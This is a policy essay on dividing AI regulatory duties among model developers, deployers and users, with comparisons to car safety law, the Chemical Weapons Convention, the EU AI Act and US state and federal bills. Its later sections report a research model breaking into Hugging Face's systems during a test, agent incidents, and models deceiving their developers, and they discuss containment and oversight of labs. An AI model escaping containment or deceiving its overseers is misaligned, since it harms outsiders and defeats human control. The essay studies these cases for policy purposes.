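| Small company that distils a leading model | 2 × 10²⁴ | $20 million | $5 million | No | No | No | No |
| Carmaker with driving software | 10²⁴ | $2 billion | $100 billion | No | No | No | Yes, unless the law exempts narrow AI |

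A revenue test is a poor substitute for a spending test, because a laboratory can spend billions on a very capable model before it sells much. A harder case for Ball and Ramakrishnan is a company that uses improved methods to reach a dangerous ability on far less than $1 billion, which a spending trigger would miss. The EU's lower compute threshold would cover such a company, but not one that distils a leading model. A spending trigger therefore suits risks that appear first at the largest laboratories, but does little about abilities that have become cheap to develop.

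A company could also try to stay below the trigger by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Legislators can prevent most of this by counting related companies' spending together, and Ball has since drafted a federal statute that defines affiliates by direct or indirect control. A joint project between independent companies would be harder to classify. An ordinary technology company's budget would be too, because its accountants would have some freedom to decide which engineers count as working on "AI research".

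### Proposals to cover inference

Ansari has gone furthest in working out what rules on inference might involve. *Beyond Training* rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict how models are run, and finds that commercial technology already exists to support 15 of them. For example, the cloud companies that check who rents a training cluster could also keep records of customers who run models at large scale.

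The ratings assume that the company running the model cooperates and that its users have at most moderate skill. None of the 20 would be adequate against a government that ran models itself and wanted to hide what it was doing. Fine-tuning can remove controls inside a model, though controls on the surrounding platform may survive. The ratings also cover only commercial services, so they don't show what a regulator could do about models run on people's own computers.

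Monitoring inference would also be more intrusive than monitoring training. A cloud company has a limited number of customers who train very large models, and to monitor them it needs to know only how many chip-hours they use. The same company may handle an enormous number of requests to run models, many sent automatically by other programs. If it has to judge what those requests are for, it may end up reading people's private questions.

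Maldonado would avoid much of this by having Congress direct CAISI, the US government's testing centre, to define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities and update the definition regularly. Capability tests can capture gains from long reasoning or distillation, whatever the model's training compute. But a model can be tested only after at least some of its training, and testing costs more than counting operations, so regulators would still need a cheap way to decide whose models to test first. They could use spending or training compute for this.

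The definition would also have to state how much inference the tester may use, because a model could miss a serious software flaw with an ordinary amount of reasoning but find it with 10,000 times as much. If the law lets developers test with a small budget, a model may pass even though a well-funded attacker could get much more out of it. Testing with an unlimited budget, however, may never end. It would be reasonable to set the budget at what a plausible attacker could afford, and to test again as computing gets cheaper.

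## Dividing duties among makers, deployers and users

After legislators decide which developers a law covers, they still have to decide which duties to give those developers and which to leave to everyone who uses their models. They can regulate both production and use. Governments have long done so for cars and chemicals, and the European Union now does so for AI.

### Car design and driving

Until the 1960s, American road safety policy was mostly about drivers. States licensed them, the police fined them, and campaigns told them to take care. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader argued in *Unsafe at Any Speed* that manufacturers knew how to make crashes less deadly and had chosen not to. The next year Congress passed one law that had federal officials set safety standards for new cars and another that pressed the states to improve driver training, licensing and roads.

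Seat belts needed rules for both manufacturers and users, since a law on wearing belts would have achieved nothing in cars without them. Manufacturers had to fit belts in new cars from 1968, but in 1983 only about 14% of people wore them. New York passed the first state law requiring people to wear belts in 1984, other states followed, and about 90% of people now wear one. The federal road safety agency estimates that a belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of dying in a crash by about 45%. If people who wear belts and people who don't crash equally often, belts prevented about 6% of front-seat deaths at the 1983 rate of use (0.14 × 45%) and prevent about 41% at the present rate.

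Deaths per mile fell by about 80% between 1966 and 2014. But they had already been falling for decades, and better roads and emergency medicine also helped. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that people in safer cars drove more dangerously and cancelled out the benefit. Most later research has found a smaller effect.

Governments can enforce design standards without approving products before they are sold. American manufacturers certify their own cars, and the regulator tests some of them and can force a recall, whereas European governments must approve each type of car before anyone can sell it. In both systems, though, officials know what a crash looks like and can stage one. Nobody can run an equivalent test for every job that people might give a general-purpose model, so car regulation is most useful as a precedent for failures that developers already understand, such as an emergency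 stop that doesn't work.

### Chemicals banned by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with a problem closer to AI's, because many lethal chemicals also have ordinary uses. Phosgene killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. Under the treaty, any toxic chemical therefore counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and holds a type and quantity consistent with that purpose.

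Inspectors can't observe what a chemical is intended for, so the Chemical Weapons Convention also controls production. It lists chemicals in three groups, according to how dangerous and commercially useful they are. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the chemicals in the first group, which includes the nerve agent sarin. A government must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of phosgene, which is in the third group, and inspectors can visit plants that make more than 200 tonnes.

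The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals omit some that have been used as weapons. Chlorine is not listed because water companies and factories use so much of it, and the Novichok nerve agents were not listed when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. The treaty still covered both because it bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. But the ban did not deter Syria, which joined the treaty in 2013 and kept using chlorine. International investigators concluded that its air force dropped the gas on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people.

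A similar scheme for AI might list dangerous abilities, require tests and tight security for models that have them, and punish harmful use of any model. It would work less well once a model is released for download, because inspectors can't count copies the way they count tonnes of phosgene.

### How the EU AI Act came to cover models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, was close to what advocates of governing use want. It banned a few practices, put heavy duties on systems used for purposes such as hiring and policing, and required little of other systems. It had no rules for models that could be used for almost any purpose.

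Suppose a small company built a recruitment tool on a large developer's model. The draft EU AI Act made the small company responsible for the quality of training data it had never seen. The developer, which had seen the data, had no duties because it hadn't sold the model for recruitment. National governments began working on the problem in late 2021. In June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT, the European Parliament voted to put duties on the developers of foundation models.

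France, Germany and Italy objected that November, in the last weeks of negotiation. Their joint paper proposed that developers follow codes of conduct and publish descriptions of their models, with no penalties at first. They argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself, which is essentially Perault's view. France and Germany also had national companies to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had both lobbied against binding rules on models. But the plan would have been hard on smaller European firms, many of which build products on American models and would have had no legal right to information about them.

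In December 2023, the negotiators agreed to keep binding duties for all general-purpose models and to add stricter ones for those with systemic risk. As a concession, they allowed developers to show compliance by following a code of practice.

### What each party owes in Europe

The July 2026 amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties on high-risk systems but not those on models. As a result, the law, which began with a focus on uses, now applies most fully to makers.

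| Party | Main duties in force in December 2026 | Main duties still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Keep technical documents, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data | Agree in writing to help providers of high-risk systems that contain the model |
| Developer of a model with systemic risk | All of the above, plus testing, risk reduction, security and reports of serious incidents | As above |
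| Provider of a system | Put a machine-readable mark on synthetic text, images, audio and video | Risk management, documents and formal checks for high-risk systems |
| Deployer | Disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on public matters | For high-risk systems, oversight by competent staff, monitoring, and notice to the people affected |

Developers who publish a model under an open licence are exempt from the duties on documentation and on informing other companies, unless the model poses systemic risk. People who use AI for personal purposes have no duties as deployers, though criminal law still applies to them.

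Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that since August the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from model developers, run its own tests and request changes. But she points out that developers still decide what counts as safe, which test is conclusive and when to stop testing, and that they don't have to disclose those decisions. An official can therefore read a reassuring result without knowing that a stricter test was available.

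One of the amendments shows how legislators can divide a single ban between two parties. Since 2 December the Act has prohibited AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or sexual images of children. A provider breaks the rule if it sells a system for that purpose, or if its system lacks adequate safeguards and such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result without much technical modification. A deployer breaks the rule only if it uses a system in order to make such images. A business that edits holiday photographs with a badly protected tool does not break the rule, although the tool's provider may.

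The preamble to the amendment states that the ban doesn't stop anyone from developing the underlying capability. Under the preamble, a provider's duties also depend on how it distributes its system, so the European Union may expect less correction after release from an open-source developer than from a company that runs its own website. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) concludes that a provider would struggle to satisfy the test with contract terms alone. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

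From December 2027, duties will also shift when somebody changes what a system is for. Under the amended text, consolidated by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), a company that turns a general chatbot into a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. The original provider must then hand over technical documents, disclose known weaknesses and give access for testing. It can avoid these duties by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Many large companies will probably add that statement to their terms, and customers who ignore it will not get the documents.

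### California, New York and China

American states have mostly regulated the makers of AI. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both laws cover developers of the most advanced models and place stricter duties on those with large revenues. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that a business doesn't fall under the New York law merely by buying an ordinary AI application.

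China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering such a service.

| Law | Training and internal use | Release | Deployment and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Large developers publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use | Developers publish a report on each new model | No duties |
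| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, with quarterly summaries | Much the same | No duties |
| China, 2023 measures | Exempt until there is a public service | A security assessment and registration for services that could influence public opinion | Service providers remove illegal content and act against users who break the law |

A duty can take effect after the conduct it covers. A Chinese company has no duties under the measures until it launches a public service, but at that point it must already have trained its model on lawfully obtained data. The measures therefore affect training without requiring a licence for it. They have much less effect on a capable model that a company does not offer to the public.

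California and New York cover such models, but mainly by requiring developers to disclose information. Neither state can refuse to let a developer train or release a model. California's SB 53, as enacted, requires developers to report losing control of a model only if someone dies or is injured, though other clauses cover catastrophes and models that dangerously deceive their developers. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, may not have to be reported. Developers generally have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York, but only 24 hours in either state in the most urgent cases.

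Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam in *United States*. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal reporting channels and whistleblower protection.

In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary but consider them incomplete. AI companies depend on personal data, cloud services, search engines and app stores, which American law has left largely unregulated. Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency for the whole field. Mondaq reports that a British parliamentary committee took a similarly broad approach in September, calling for a law covering the entire life of an AI system and everyone in its supply chain.

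### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have also tried to divide regulation between the federal and state governments by stage. A draft that two House members published in June 2026 would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build models, while leaving states free to regulate use. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the draft would have displaced a California law under which developers publish summaries of their training data.

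*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills on frontier AI that were pending at the start of December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in the stage at which the government could block a model.

The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on information. Its July version would have required developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and accept outside reviews. Companies that only use other people's tools would have had the lightest duties. The July version would also have let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development work over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The revised bill sets no binding federal safety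 standards.

The MONITOR Act controls release. A developer would need approval before putting an advanced model on the market, after independent organisations had checked it.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would intervene earliest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before staff or customers used them. Officials could limit how fast a developer's models improve and require people to oversee AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

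Two of the bills rely on private organisations to do the checking. Ramzanali and Lenhart observe that the body that polices American stockbrokers has real authority only because a federal agency supervises it and Congress wrote the laws it enforces. They also report that a draft bill Anthropic shared with legislators would have let developers pay their own evaluators. An evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, so who chooses and pays evaluators may matter as much as when they evaluate.

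### Four tests for placing a duty

The laws above put duties on different people without giving a common reason. Shavell's work on liability, together with the car and chemical precedents, suggests four tests for assigning duties.

- **Who can see the risk?** A duty is wasted on someone who can't tell when danger is present.
- **Who can prevent it most cheaply?** The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made this question central to accident law in 1970. The cost includes whatever honest users lose.
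- **Can anyone repair the harm?** If a court can put most of it right, the law can wait for evidence. If not, somebody has to act first.
- **Can an outsider observe that stage?** Otherwise the careful comply and the careless ignore the rule.

The answers may point to more than one party, but a second duty usually adds less protection than the first. Suppose a developer's safeguard stops 90% of attempts to misuse a model and a deployer's stops 80%. If they fail independently, 2% of attempts get past both (0.1 × 0.2), so adding the deployer's safeguard to the developer's stops only another 8% of attempts. The second safeguard would have to be cheap to be worth requiring, especially since a trick that gets past one filter often gets past the next. A legislature that puts every duty on everyone may therefore multiply compliance costs for much the same protection.

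### A biased hiring tool

The vendor of a biased hiring tool knows how the tool works, the employer knows how it uses the tool's scores, and the applicant knows that she was rejected.

A vendor can test a hiring tool once for all its customers. If the test costs $300,000 and 1,000 employers would otherwise spend $3,000 each, this saves $2.7 million. But the vendor can't test everything, because each employer chooses its own cutoff score. Suppose 40% of men and 36% of women score above 70, while 10% of men and 6% of women score above 85. With the same software, an employer that interviews everyone above 70 has an impact ratio (the women's selection rate divided by the men's) of 0.9, while one that interviews only those above 85 has a ratio of 0.6, well below the usual warning level of 0.8.

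If the applicant finds out, a court or a manager can usually repair some of the harm by reconsidering the application or paying compensation. Vendors are also easier to monitor than employers, as New York City's experience suggests. The sensible division is for vendors to test their tools and disclose the results, and for employers to check their own cut-offs, tell applicants that they use the software and explain rejections. The developer of the underlying general-purpose model can contribute little beyond accurate information about it.

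From December 2027, an employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants may count as the provider of a high-risk system under the EU's rules. This puts the provider's duties on the only party that knows what the chatbot is being used for, but a small firm whose manager pasted in a few CVs may not expect to take them on.

### Help with making a pathogen

Someone who wants a model's help to start an epidemic knows the risk but doesn't intend to prevent it. Criminal law has to cover him, but it can't repair the harm if it fails to deter him, so somebody else must act earlier.

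A developer that hosts its own model can see a user's questions. A company that has built a homework app on the model can often see them too, but a small software company would struggle to recognise a dangerous question about viruses. The developer can employ specialists and protect every such app at once, so it can usually provide the main safeguard at lower cost, while the app's owner could pass on warnings and help to identify an account. A university or drug company that needs fewer restrictions knows who works in its laboratories, so it can take on the duty of deciding which staff get access.

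Companies that make DNA to order can see another part of the plan, so a duty to screen orders belongs with them.

If the developer publishes the model's parameters, neither the developer nor anyone else can monitor the model's conversations. Outsiders can observe the model and still change the outcome only before publication. The tests therefore support a duty to check for this ability before release, and perhaps a power to stop publication, even for those who would regulate nearly everything else at the point of use. They don't establish how dangerous a model must be to justify using that power.

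SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks but leaves them to set their own limits. MONITOR and SAFE AI would let officials refuse a release.

### Harm inside the developer's own systems

The duty to prevent harm during training and testing belongs with the developer, since there may be no deployer or customer to regulate at that stage. Only the developer knows what it is running, and it can isolate the model more easily than every other company on the internet can prepare for an escape. Hugging Face could have closed some of the gaps in its own security, but it had no way of knowing that OpenAI was running the test. The difficulty is that outsiders can hardly observe training and testing.

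Laws that apply only once a model is sold or offered to the public may not cover models used only inside a company. The research model behind most of the July attack had no customers, so neither China's measures nor MONITOR's approval for release would have covered it. The EU's position is unclear. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that models that never leave the company may still fall under the Act.

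SAFE AI would cover internal deployment, but its evaluators' tests would need the same containment as the developer's own tests. The bill's liability clause looks better suited to the problem, because liability depends on what the model did to an outsider, not on whether the company had released the model.

The European Commission withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed pressure for a replacement after the incidents with agents, some of which happened before any commercial deployment. The EU's revised law on defective products, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. But only individuals can claim under it, so it would not help a company whose servers a research model had broken into.

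Incident reports and whistleblower protection help outsiders observe this stage, as long as the developer's staff recognise what has happened. Evaluators inside the company would see more. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams in the laboratories, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants independent evaluators there too. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that his outline for legislation would also require a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally.

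### Where the disagreement remains

People who use the four tests to assign a duty to the same developer can still disagree about how much it should demand. Suppose a further three-month check on a model would cost society $1 billion in delayed benefits, and a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm. Someone who thinks the check would cut the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5% expects it to save $5 billion and will support it. Someone who thinks it would cut the chance from 0.01% to 0.005% expects it to save $50 million and will oppose it.

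People who otherwise favour light regulation disagree about the hiring case. Perault would rely mostly on existing discrimination law. Ball and Ramakrishnan would object to formal assessments by employers but might tolerate a short explanation to a rejected applicant. Advocates for job seekers would regard that explanation as the minimum.

On pathogens, Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into defences, while Hendrycks and colleagues would ban publication of the most dangerous models. New evidence about how much models help an attacker could narrow this dispute but would not end it, because a ban would also take a useful tool away from honest biologists, and people disagree about how much that loss matters.

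In the internal case, the developer is plainly the right party to hold responsible, but people disagree about how to oversee it. Resident inspectors learn a great deal about what a laboratory can do, and Howard feared that a few officials and companies would share the most powerful models between them. Incident reports give the state less knowledge and power, but they come after the event and depend on the company's own account. Some legislators consider even resident inspectors too weak a measure. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI, while Amodei calls stopping development neither feasible nor desirable and would slow it down instead.
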